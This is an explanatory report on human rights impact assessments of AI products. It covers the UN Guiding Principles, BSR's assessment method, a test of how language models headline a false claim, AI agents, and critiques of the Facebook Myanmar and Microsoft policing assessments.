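# Human Rights Impact Assessment of AI Products and Deployments

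## What is a human rights impact assessment, and why is it applied to AI?

Spain's national football league introduced biometric systems in stadiums to identify spectators by bodily features, such as the face or a fingerprint. The league was later fined for allegedly failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment first. It contested the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) cites the case as an example of businesses trying to shed responsibility for the AI tools they use.

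A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) studies how a product or activity affects, or could affect, people's internationally recognised rights, and what the company should do about it. For the stadium system, an assessor would probably start with privacy, then ask whether the system misidentifies members of some ethnic groups more often than others, and whether fans would still hold up a protest banner in front of it. The people whose rights are in question, called rights-holders, need not be customers or users. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never have heard of the company that wrote it. Terms are used loosely. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from a consultancy that has carried out many such studies, treats "human rights assessment" as nearly the same thing, except that an HRIA generally goes deeper and involves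 direct contact with affected people.

An HRIA measures risks to people, such as a false match that keeps a spectator out of the ground, rather than risks to the league, such as a fine or a bad headline. Wielga's 2016 teaching note, *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, uses "human rights risks" only for risks to rights-holders, not for the trouble those risks may bring the company. Risks to people often create risks for the company too, but less so when the people harmed are few or poor, or do not know that an AI system judged them, because such people seldom sue.

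### What companies should do under the UN Guiding Principles

The method's present form comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They cover states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and remedy for victims. Companies should respect, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. The International Bill consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two treaties that codify it, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. A company should not narrow the list in advance, because a business can affect virtually any right on it.

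Principle 17 concerns human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company assesses its effects on human rights, acts on the findings, tracks the results and reports on them. A company may include this process in its ordinary risk management, provided that it considers risks to people as well as to itself. It should start early, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. For example, a football league could agree with its supplier on who is responsible for spectators' data before any scanner is installed.

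Principle 18 describes how a company should assess its human rights impacts. The company should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people it may affect or, where it cannot reach them, credible substitutes such as human rights defenders. The aim is to find out how a specific activity affects particular people in a specific setting, so a generic list of AI risks is not enough. The company should repeat the assessment before a launch or a major change, and periodically after that. Repeating it is important for AI because a supplier can alter a model after the buyer has assessed it.

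Under Principle 19, the company acts on the findings. It assigns responsibility to someone at the right level and makes sure that budgets and oversight allow a real response. Under Principle 20, it tracks whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from affected people. Under Principle 21, it should report enough for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate, although it may respect legitimate commercial confidentiality. Where the risks are severe, it should report formally. If the company finds that it has caused or contributed to a harm, it should also provide or cooperate in remedy under Principle 22, such as an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

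An HRIA is one way of doing the assessment in this cycle. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) points out that companies should carry out due diligence, but that the UN Guiding Principles do not require an HRIA as such. It recommends one where a company has already found heightened risks. A company can therefore meet Principle 18 by other means, and a company that commissions an excellent HRIA but does not act on its findings has not done due diligence.

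The United Nations text does not legally bind companies. It creates no new obligations in international law, and national law still decides who is liable for what. Respecting human rights is a standard of conduct expected of every company, whatever its size and wherever it operates, even where local law demands less. A company cannot make up for failing to meet this standard by doing good elsewhere. Some legislatures have since imposed binding due diligence duties. The law firm Freshfields points to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, the EU AI Act and national supply chain laws, which also cover certain AI-related risks.

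### Causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its involvement. If an employer screens job applications with an AI tool that marks down applicants with disabilities, and turns them away as a result, the employer causes the harm. It should stop the harm, prevent it from happening again, and provide remedy to the applicants it rejected.

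Suppose the developer had seen the lower scores in its own tests and sold the tool without a warning. The employer still made the decisions, but the developer contributed to the discrimination. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the developer should stop contributing, for instance by correcting or withdrawing the tool, and help remedy the harm. It should also use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever causes a harm. A developer may have it through licence terms, technical support or control over updates.

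The hardest case is when the same developer buys labelled training data from a contractor that exploits its workers, but did nothing to bring the exploitation about. The developer is then directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, and should still try to prevent or mitigate it. If it lacks leverage, it should look for ways to gain some, such as offering the contractor help or joining forces with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how leaving would affect the workers. The developer need not provide remedy itself, though it may choose to. How long it can reasonably stay depends on how severe the abuse is and whether it has another source for the data.

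It can be hard to tell whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. If the developer had set deadlines that the contractor could meet only through unlawful overtime, most assessors would say that the developer contributed. A company that contributed has more duties, above all to take part in remedy, so it has a reason to play down its role. The football league's defence that someone else processed the data is an example.

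Deployers, the organisations that put an AI product to use, have particular trouble gaining leverage over their suppliers. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, only a few large businesses design and develop AI, so a buyer cannot easily threaten to switch. The Working Group suggests that customers act together to press a developer when a single customer could not. It also advises buyers to demand documentation that helps explain how the system works at the time of purchase, while they still can, and to require suppliers to cooperate in remedy. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that buyers know what to ask for, and by the Working Group's own account many companies have only begun to work out how the AI they buy affects people's rights.

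### How the method reached technology companies

The HRIA is older than the UN Guiding Principles. Wielga traces it to development policy, where donor agencies have tried since 1995 to understand how their programmes affect human rights, and to the environmental impact assessment, which took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. The first HRIAs dealt with government policies, infrastructure and trade agreements. Assessments of businesses came later and mostly concerned projects with a large physical footprint, such as open-pit mines, oil and gas operations, plantations and factories. The environmental model never fitted perfectly, because nobody can measure a loss of dignity or free expression the way they measure water quality.

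Technology companies began using HRIAs largely through the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups concerned with privacy and free expression online. Its guidelines require member companies to conduct HRIAs when they introduce technologies that may jeopardise either. Wielga reported in 2016 that such assessments were said to exist but that no company had published one. The practice grew nonetheless. In *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, the consultancy BSR says it helped set up the Initiative and has carried out around 100 human rights assessments with technology companies over two decades.

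Guidance for digital products lagged behind. An assessor can visit the village next to a mine, but a credit-scoring model has no site, and the people it affects may live in many countries and never meet. Kernell and Veiberg wrote their guidance for the Danish Institute for Human Rights to fill this gap, after a workshop with 20 expert reviewers in November 2019 and with comments from staff at Facebook, Google and Microsoft, among others. It is for companies that develop or buy digital products, and for public bodies. Its scenarios include a supermarket whose cameras use facial recognition to see how shoppers respond to products, a bank that feeds outside data into a credit algorithm, and a warehouse that considers biometric trackers to make its workers more productive.

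Kernell and Veiberg advise limiting an HRIA to a particular product, place and stage of the product's life to keep it feasible. To keep their guidance focused, they also leave out several subjects, including labour conditions in the hardware supply chain, the climate effects of data centres and job losses from automation, though they say these may be highly relevant. A company could therefore follow the guidance faithfully and still produce an assessment that omits some of the effects of AI that people worry about most.

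### The B-Tech project, and a separate report on states

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) runs the B-Tech project to promote the use of the UN Guiding Principles in the technology sector. According to OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), the project gives states and technology companies practical guidance on their respective roles and convenes a group of companies that learn from one another. OHCHR's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, which sets out the project's guidance for lawmakers, advises that regulation should treat companies differently depending on whether they cause a harm, contribute to it or are directly linked to it.

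After six months of research and consultation, B-Tech released three papers in November 2023 on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content: one on responsible development and deployment, a taxonomy of the human rights harms connected to generative AI, and an overview of company practice. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) especially emphasizes the developers of advanced foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. If these developers carry out thorough due diligence, everyone further down the chain can build on it.

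The project's more recent work is a toolkit for bringing human rights into every stage of the AI lifecycle, from design to use. OHCHR and three partner organisations discussed it at an event in Geneva on 8 July 2026. *Human Rights at the drawing board*, an account by Research ICT Africa, which was on the panel, records a complaint that when products for African, Asian and Latin American markets are designed elsewhere, due diligence tends to become a compliance exercise that ends before the products arrive. Pria Chetty, the organisation's director, proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already produce, so that the obligations accompany the product. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, had published its own due diligence guidance for AI that February, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.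 Its participants at the event thought that companies already had the framework they needed and that the problem was implementation and enforcement.

The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes a separate OHCHR report, dated 18 June 2026, on the obligations of states regarding human rights due diligence and AI. Companies are expected to carry out due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles, whereas states have binding obligations under international law. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, explains that the report derives the states' duty from general international law, especially environmental law. A state must act on risks that it knows of or ought to know of, and it can hardly claim to be unaware of algorithmic bias, which researchers have already documented. In areas such as policing, migration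 and welfare, a state that cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of a system may have to refrain from using it. The report also affects companies indirectly, because states should regulate them and attach human rights conditions to what they buy. García Salamanca also observes that the report proposes no binding mechanism against states that fail to meet their obligations.

### Why human rights, and where they fall short

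The main argument for assessing the social effects of AI against human rights, rather than a set of ethical principles, is that the list of rights already exists. The UN B-Tech Project describes human rights as offering agreed norms and a shared language. An engineer, a regulator and a protester can then mean the same thing by "privacy" even when they disagree about a product. By contrast, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights counts over 50 AI governance initiatives based on principles of ethics, responsibility or safety, and it blames inconsistent regulation partly on the lack of agreement about what "ethics" means. A company also cannot tailor the Universal Declaration to suit its products, as it could with principles it drafted itself.

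The list is also valid across borders. This is important for AI because a product can comply with every law in its developer's country and still harm people in the country that imports it. Chetty made this point in Geneva and, according to Research ICT Africa, added that the Universal Declaration "does not scale down at borders".

People can agree on a list of rights and still disagree on how to apply it. Wielga asks what a right to a living wage means in a place where nearly everyone is a subsistence farmer or petty trader, and whether one study can competently cover free speech, trade unions and health care. AI products raise the same difficulty. An algorithm that removes threatening posts protects some people's security but will also delete some lawful speech, and the list of rights does not specify how strict the algorithm should be. BSR adds that an HRIA is more qualitative than quantitative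 and does not replace technical assessment. For example, an HRIA can establish that a biased hiring tool would violate the right to non-discrimination, but measuring the bias requires a technical assessment.

A deeper objection is that human rights belong mainly to individuals, and some social harms violate no individual's rights. BSR concedes that the method doesn't cover certain risks, such as those that do not concern people, but holds that most effects on people and society are also effects on human rights. Its guide partly addresses the difficult cases with the idea of cumulative impacts. One AI-generated picture with a sexist stereotype does little harm, but a tool that consistently produces such pictures for a growing audience may over time contribute to a rise in violence against women, which violates the victims' rights. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human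 rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the June 2026 report similarly holds that due diligence must be able to address collective, group-based and cumulative harms.

A human rights impact assessment works better when a harm has identifiable victims, though tracing their injuries to one company's product will often be impossible. If cheap synthetic text gradually makes people trust all news a little less, each of them is still free to speak, read and vote, so an assessor checking a list of rights may find nothing to record. The same is true if AI concentrates economic power in a few firms that mistreat no one. Many people would call these serious harms, and a company needs some measure besides human rights to assess them.

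## How is an AI product assessed?

In its February 2025 guide, BSR divides an assessment into seven steps but says there is no single right way to do one. To illustrate what each step produces, suppose a company plans to sell police forces a software package with two functions. One is a chatbot that answers questions from the public, such as how to report a stolen bicycle. The other compares faces in camera footage with a database of photographs.

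### From the scope to a list of impacts

The first step is to define the scope and write a short description of it. An assessment can cover a model, a feature, a category of technology, a market, a business partner or a single sale. For the police package, a sensible scope would be one force's use of both functions in one city. If the company asks for a study of only the chatbot, the assessment will not cover wrongful arrests.

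Next, the assessor secures support inside the company. The people who will give interviews, comment on drafts or use the findings need to know what the assessment is for and what they will have to do. If this goes well, engineers will explain how the face-matching tool fails, and a manager will expect to act on the report.

The third step is gathering evidence. BSR lists academic research, reports by civil society and the media, government disclosures, details of how the product works and where it will be available, and any technical test results. For the face-matching tool, the most useful evidence would probably be its error rates for people of different ethnicities, ages and sexes. The assessor also ends up with a list of questions the evidence does not answer, which is just as useful.

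In the fourth step, consultation, the assessor puts those questions to the company's staff, then to outside experts, civil society groups and, where possible, the people affected. They describe how the product would work in practice. A defence lawyer might explain, for example, that local officers tend to treat a computer match as proof.

In the fifth step, the assessor considers how the product could affect each internationally recognised right. BSR provides a summary list with 29 entries, from the right to life to internet access. The assessor writes the possible effects as impact statements, which should be more specific when the scope is narrower. For the police package, one statement might be that a false match leads officers to arrest someone who was never at the scene. Another might be that the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a police station. The assessor then drops any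 irrelevant rights.

Going through the whole list takes time, but BSR argues that assessors are more likely to miss impacts outside their own experience if they start from a ready-made list of AI risks or from nothing. The assessor should also look for harms that lead to other harms. In BSR's example, a chatbot reveals someone's personal data, a stranger publishes the person's address, and an attacker turns up there. Similarly, a wrongful arrest could lead someone to lose their job and then their home.

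### Ranking the impacts

The sixth step rates each impact on four factors to help a company decide where to start when it cannot deal with every impact at once. The first three factors make up severity. Scale is how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it. Scope here means how many people the harm affects. Remediability is how far a remedy could return them to their previous position or an equivalent one. The fourth factor is likelihood, which is the chance that the harm will occur or how often it does. Severity and likelihood together determine salience.

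BSR's standard criteria use five levels for each factor so that companies can enter the results in their ordinary risk management systems. The invented example below uses scores from 1 to 4 to keep the arithmetic simple. A higher score always means a worse problem, so remediability is scored as difficulty of remedy.

| Factor (invented scores) | Chatbot gives wrong opening hours | Police arrest the wrong person after a false face match |
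|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4 | 1 |
| Scale | 1 | 4 |
| Difficulty of remedy | 1 | 4 |
| Severity (sum of the three) | 6 | 9 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The arrest is clearly more severe than the wrong opening hours, yet adding the four scores makes the two problems look equally urgent, and so does multiplying them, since both products are 16. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies that have to prioritise should begin with the most severe impacts, or with those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The arrest qualifies on both grounds. Nobody can give back a month in jail, whereas a visitor who finds the police station closed can return the next day. The company should still correct the opening hours, and may well do so first if it takes five minutes, because Principle 24 applies when the two tasks compete for the same staff or money.

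Principle 24 does not mention likelihood. BSR paraphrases it as putting first the impacts that are "most severe and likely", which gives probability more weight than the original does. Likelihood is still useful for choosing between two harms of similar severity, but the danger is that it cancels out a difference in severity, as it does in the totals here. The chatbot error gains three points for being common, which erases the arrest's three-point lead for severity.

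Adding up scores has other problems. The numbers are only ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 on scale may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. A moderate harm that affects nearly everyone and is fairly hard to remedy might score 2 for scale, 4 for scope and 3 for difficulty of remedy. Its severity score would then be 9, the same as for the wrongful arrest. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. If most of the false matches involve one ethnic minority, the package raises a problem of discrimination that a low score for scope would not reveal.

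Likelihood depends on what the assessor counts. Suppose that one search in 10,000 leads to a wrongful arrest. The likelihood for a single search is then in BSR's lowest band, 0 to 10%. But if the police force runs 100,000 searches a year, it should expect about ten wrongful arrests, and at least one is almost certain, which puts the likelihood in the highest band. An assessor who wants a reassuring result can count by single search without making an arithmetic error. BSR warns that severity and likelihood are often hard to measure precisely and that assessors should not let numbers constrain their professional judgement. That is good advice, but readers then need the reasons behind a score as well as the score.

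The seventh step is to choose a response. The assessor considers how the company is involved in each impact and how much leverage it has. The company runs the chatbot's software, so it can correct the chatbot directly. The police make the arrests, so the company has to address those through its customer. It could raise the similarity score the tool requires to report a match, or use the contract to forbid arrests based on a match alone. If neither would work, it could decline to sell the face-matching function. Standalone assessments usually end with a list of such recommendations, and some also judge how well the company already manages each impact.

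### Turning the factors into tests

Much of this ranking rests on judgement, but technical tests can provide evidence for some of it. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) converted scale, scope and likelihood into measurements of what language models write. They chose news headlines because newsrooms already use such models to draft them and many people read only the headline. Their test case was Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants were eating residents' pets in Springfield, Ohio.

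Raman and colleagues took 14 news articles from the days around the debate, each from a different outlet, including Fox, Reuters, three Ohio newspapers and *The Haitian Times*. They had five models write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instruction. Some versions asked for a "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative" headline, while others just asked for a headline. The researchers sorted the results by whether the headline stated that the claim was false, discredited it less directly or left it uncorrected. They used these categories to represent scale, and the share of headlines in each to represent likelihood. For scope, they checked how often the headlines that left the claim uncorrected referred to Haitians, immigrants or migrants, since such headlines could stir up hostility towards a particular group.

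Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Uncorrected headlines that named the ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% |
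| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% |

Which model did best depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 3.7 explicitly corrected the claim most often and Gemini 2.0 Flash least often, while GPT-4o had the fewest failures and LLaMA 4 Maverick the most. Newer models have superseded all five, so the percentages don't show how the models newsrooms use today would perform, though anyone could repeat the test.

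When Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed, it also named the ethnic group more often than the other models did. Raman and colleagues take this to mean that a model can reduce the scale and likelihood of a harm while increasing its scope, but their figures support this only weakly. DeepSeek V3's rate was just one percentage point lower, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed so rarely that only about 10% of all its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named the group, compared with about 17% for LLaMA 4 Maverick. A Haitian family in Springfield would presumably care more about the number of such headlines than about their share of the failures.

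Small gaps between models mean little. The researchers sorted the generated headlines by keyword, and the results matched their hand labels for a sample of 120 about 79% of the time. The categories are also debatable. The researchers counted a headline that called the claims "debunked" as only an implicit correction, and they counted one about a mayor in another Ohio town as a failure even though it didn't mention pets.

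The tests do not measure remediability because a model's output does not reveal it. Whether anyone corrects a false headline depends on the newsroom, for instance on whether an editor checks the text before publication. Raman and colleagues therefore considered remediability after the tests and judged it to be limited, since many people see a headline on social media and never see the correction.

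They also had to decide what counts as a high or low risk, which their measurements only partly determined. They rated the likelihood of harm to the right to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly intensified an article's political slant in only 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The rating seems to rest mainly on the finding that all five models named the group's ethnicity far more often than the original headlines, only two of which named it. Another assessor could reasonably have called the likelihood moderate. The tests also covered only one event, in English, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures would need substantial changes for use in a field such as health care.

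### Whom to consult about a general-purpose model

For the police package, an assessor can fairly easily identify whom to consult. Those affected include people who live near the cameras, protesters who march past them and anyone police have already arrested after a false match. BSR advises looking especially for people who need to stay hidden and people made vulnerable by discriminatory laws, social prejudice or circumstances such as poverty and disability. An undocumented migrant is unlikely to accept an invitation from a police supplier, so the assessor would have to go through a lawyer or a migrants' organisation.

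BSR considers direct contact with affected people difficult and suggests using a company's existing channels, such as user research. That could work for the chatbot, but the people in the camera footage are not users. BSR also recommends outside help with some groups, such as children, whose informed consent an interviewer must take particular care to obtain.

General-purpose language models make the choice much harder, because their developers do not know in advance who will use them or for what. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) reports on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how they use language models in law, education and journalism. With some exceptions, interviewees in the Global South used the models more ambitiously than those in the Global North, often to make up for a shortage of lawyers, teachers or journalists. They were also generally more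 positive about the effects.

In Singapore, small claims tribunals hear cases without lawyers, and a chatbot gives people legal information they might otherwise have to pay for. If the chatbot makes a mistake, a claimant may lose a case that a lawyer could have won. The same mistake would do less damage in a law firm where someone checks every answer. In Mexico, one teacher had pupils put maths and physics questions to ChatGPT and then check its answers, which is good practice in critical thinking. But some Mexican schools have only one computer, and some teachers had received no guidance on using the models. An assessor in California who considered only a well-equipped school would miss both the pupils who cannot use the tool and those who rely on it without supervision.

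These differences affect the ranking. A wrong answer about the law might score 1 for scale in one country and 3 in another, and an average of the two would be inaccurate for both. It makes more sense to assess a general-purpose model use by use, with the developer covering the most common or dangerous uses and each deployer covering its own.

Popken and Raman interviewed companies that build language models, and none said that it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once. Companies that assessed human rights risks at all mostly did so when building a model into an application, which is late if the problem is in the model itself.

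The interviews are a limited substitute for consultation. They averaged little more than two people per country, so they can reveal uses that a developer had not thought of, but not how common those uses are. The interviewees were also experts and professionals, rather than a cross-section of the people a model affects. A lawyer in Qatar can describe how colleagues save time by using a model to translate interviews, but a person whose words the model mistranslates may not think the time saved justifies the errors.

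### Products that change after the assessment

All seven steps assume that the product people use is roughly the one the assessor studied. This assumption fails for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or moving data between services, and may delegate parts of the work to other agents. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) describes a discussion of the problem organised by the Global Network Initiative. One of the speakers was Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation.

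Memory is one reason an assessment of an agent goes out of date. An agent that stores information from past tasks can combine scattered details into a profile of someone. Yang cites research in which language models inferred the location, income and sex of Reddit users from their profiles with up to 85% accuracy, even when the profiles were anonymised. An assessor who examines an agent at launch sees it with an empty memory. A year later, each user's copy will hold different information that the assessor has not seen.

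Agents also gain access to new tools. An agent that can read a calendar poses modest risks, but the same agent with access to medical records and a bank account could do serious harm. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise found that the data and tools an agent can access matter for how data protection law applies. Consent also becomes less meaningful, because a person who agreed to calendar access may not have foreseen what the agent would later do with the information. Someone harmed by a long chain of automated actions may be unable to find out what happened, let alone get a remedy.

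Finally, customers put agents to new uses. Suppose the police in the invented example connect the face-matching tool to an agent that predicts where crimes will occur, searches the footage and opens a case file on whoever it matches. The tool has not changed, but fewer people can now catch a false match before it leads to an arrest, so the old likelihood score of 1 is no longer valid. Wisniak singled out such combinations of prediction, biometric matching and case management as particularly worrying, because in policing and immigration enforcement the most autonomous systems tend to target the people least able to resist them.

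ECNL proposes repeating due diligence throughout an AI agent's life. It also proposes assessing agents by specific use and sector, because "agentic AI" covers tasks from booking a haircut to probing government computer systems. Yang, writing for the Global Network Initiative, says practitioners should look for risks before harms appear. The Initiative is working with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi to give underrepresented groups more of a voice in AI governance.

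In principle, assessment should be repeated as a product changes, but consultation takes months and an agent can receive a new tool in an afternoon. Companies are unlikely to interview migrants' organisations again after every update. A compromise might be to repeat the ranking whenever an agent gains access to a new kind of sensitive data, can take a new kind of action or enters a new sector, and to consult people again if the severity of any impact rises. The developer can anticipate new data access and new actions, but it often depends on customers to tell it when an agent enters a new sector, so it would need to require this in their contracts.

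## What have companies' assessments found, and how rigorous were they?

In late 2018 Facebook published in full an assessment it had commissioned from BSR of Facebook's role in Myanmar. Over the previous five years, Facebook had become the main way people in Myanmar used the internet. Military officers, officials and some Buddhist monks had used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 650,000 Rohingya fled after soldiers burned their villages and killed and raped many people, and United Nations investigators recommended prosecuting the military for genocide.

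### What BSR left out in Myanmar

*Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) criticises BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar in detail. By their account, BSR followed the usual method, consulting people in Myanmar, considering the effects on their rights and judging how far Facebook was involved. It concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to any harm. BSR thought Facebook could reduce discrimination by enforcing and publicising its rules for users and helping people learn digital skills.

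Latonero and Agarwal object that BSR did not discuss News Feed, the software that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. News Feed favoured posts likely to hold people's attention or prompt likes, comments and shares. This suits a business that sells advertising, but it can also spread inflammatory falsehoods. They also object that BSR never mentioned the government's decades of abuse of the Rohingya. They argue that BSR therefore put too much weight on the people who misused Facebook and too little on how the company designed and ran it.

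The usual method puts the most severe impacts first, so leaving out the abuse of the Rohingya was a failure to apply the method rather than a flaw in it. The omission of News Feed is better evidence for Latonero and Agarwal's main claim, that the usual methods miss the effects of algorithms. An interviewer can learn from a villager that a false post led to an attack, but not how many people saw the post because the software promoted it. Finding that out would require Facebook to give its ranking data to someone able to analyse it. Latonero and Agarwal do not measure how much News Feed added to the violence, so they show that BSR skipped an important question but not what the answer would have been.

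They want assessors to work with computer scientists and social scientists, and to look for discrimination that appears only within subgroups. In 2018, for example, researchers tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made more errors on women than on men and on darker skin than on lighter skin, and their error rates were especially high for darker-skinned women. Interviews alone would probably not have revealed this.

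BSR's finding that Facebook did not contribute to the harm is also open to doubt because civil society leaders from Myanmar warned the company repeatedly between 2015 and 2017. Some travelled to its headquarters in California, and they compared the posts to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. John Ruggie, the chief drafter of the UN Guiding Principles, wrote in November 2018 that a company might unwittingly get a severe case wrong once or twice, but that if it persistently refused to change, one had to conclude that it was contributing to the harm.

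After the assessment, Facebook adopted a separate human rights policy for moderating content and hired more reviewers who could read Burmese. According to Latonero and Agarwal, it did not re-examine News Feed or its business model. It also commissioned assessments for Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka.

Facebook's assessment of Myanmar came too late to help the Rohingya. Latonero and Agarwal argue that Facebook should have assessed Myanmar before expanding there, and then repeated the assessment. Much of the evidence was already available. The government had denied the Rohingya citizenship and used the law to silence journalists, and only about 1% of the population had been online before the telecoms market opened. These facts would have justified hiring Burmese speakers much sooner, though no assessor could have predicted a genocide from them.

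### Microsoft's products for American police

In 2021 a group of shareholders asked Microsoft to find out whether its products were helping the authorities to abuse people of colour. They withdrew their resolution when the company agreed to pay for an independent assessment. The law firm Foley Hoag, which had helped Ruggie draft the UN Guiding Principles, carried it out. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) examines the cloud and AI products that Microsoft licenses to police and immigration authorities in the United States.

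The shareholders had also wanted the assessment to cover the US military, but Microsoft objected that this would make it too broad, and Foley Hoag left the military out. Foley Hoag also did not read individual contracts, because Microsoft has so many and they contain confidential information. This is a serious gap because how far Microsoft is involved in a harm depends on what it agreed to do for each customer, and the contracts would be the best evidence of that.

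Foley Hoag, a large American law firm, interviewed more than 50 people, including 11 Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations, such as civil liberties groups, racial justice groups and investment firms. Three former officials gave the government's perspective. The firm describes no interviews with people whom the police had watched or arrested with the help of a Microsoft product. It could presumably have found some through the groups it interviewed, rather than relying on those groups to speak for them.

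The Microsoft assessment identified discriminatory surveillance, invasion of privacy, and discriminatory arrest and imprisonment as the main harms. It found no case in which Microsoft itself caused such harm. Its other conclusions depend on how closely Microsoft worked with the customer.

| Product | Microsoft's part | Foley Hoag's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and its AI services | Licenses tools with which an agency builds its own systems | "At most" directly linked to harm, with good arguments on both sides |
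| Other companies' police apps that run on Azure | Offers them in an online store and labels some "preferred solutions" | No need to decide |
| The New York police's Domain Awareness System | Developed it jointly with the police | Directly linked to harm; whether it also contributed is a close question |

The Domain Awareness System combines camera feeds, licence plate records, emergency calls and arrest records for New York police officers. Under an agreement with Microsoft, the police would receive 30% of the revenue whenever the company sold the system to another customer. Microsoft's responsibility to help provide remedy depends on whether it contributed to harm through the system.

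Foley Hoag made 23 recommendations. For example, it suggested that Microsoft refer to human rights in its contracts with government agencies, train high-risk agencies before supplying them, and open a channel through which civil society groups could comment on its products. It also suggested that Microsoft might support remedies, such as funding for racial justice projects, where Microsoft had helped develop a tool for police and its responsibility was unclear. In almost all the recommendations, Foley Hoag asked Microsoft only to "consider" something, so Microsoft could comply with most of them without changing its practices. None has a deadline.

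Foley Hoag's assessment of Microsoft includes criticism. It praises the company as a human rights leader on the first page, but later reports that the company's teams did not typically follow a formal procedure for identifying human rights risks. They relied on capable staff to notice problems and pass them on.

### Did Foley Hoag judge Microsoft too leniently?

The advocacy group Open MIC helped develop the shareholder resolution and was among those Foley Hoag interviewed. In *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, it supports the recommendations but rejects much of the reasoning.

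Open MIC correctly objects that Foley Hoag cited none of the UN B-Tech Project's guidance for technology companies. Foley Hoag relied instead on the UN Guiding Principles, general UN guidance on interpreting them, a BSR paper, an article about cloud computing and comments by Ruggie about banks.

It is harder to say whether the missing guidance would have changed the result. B-Tech holds that a technology company can contribute to harm through the way customers use its products, but that does not mean Microsoft did. Foley Hoag also limited its "at most" conclusion to customers who license a product without further help. B-Tech's factors for judging contribution include whether the company made the harm possible, encouraged it, or should have known of the risk and did nothing. Microsoft has a defence on the last factor because it had taken some action, such as banning American police departments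 from using its facial recognition service.

Foley Hoag's own text contains a better argument than the one Open MIC made. Foley Hoag quotes Ruggie as asking how far a company "enabled, encouraged, or motivated" the harm. But in assessing whether Microsoft contributed to harm through the New York system, it considers only encouraging and motivating. It then uses the idea that such technology enables abuse to support the lesser finding of a direct link. If enabling abuse counts towards contribution, as both Ruggie and B-Tech say, the case against Microsoft is stronger than Foley Hoag allowed.

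Foley Hoag's comparison of cloud services to building materials is misleading for ordinary Azure customers. It argues that a seller of materials cannot answer for everything a customer builds. But unlike that seller, a cloud provider keeps the customer's data on its own machines and can cut off the service later, as Microsoft did in 2025. Foley Hoag does not extend this defence to the New York system, because Microsoft helped design the finished product there.

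### The Azure investigation

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already commissioned one review of how Israel's defence ministry used its technology, and had announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza.

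Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the lawyers and their technical consultants examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the ministry's files, because the company protects its customers' privacy. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. In September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

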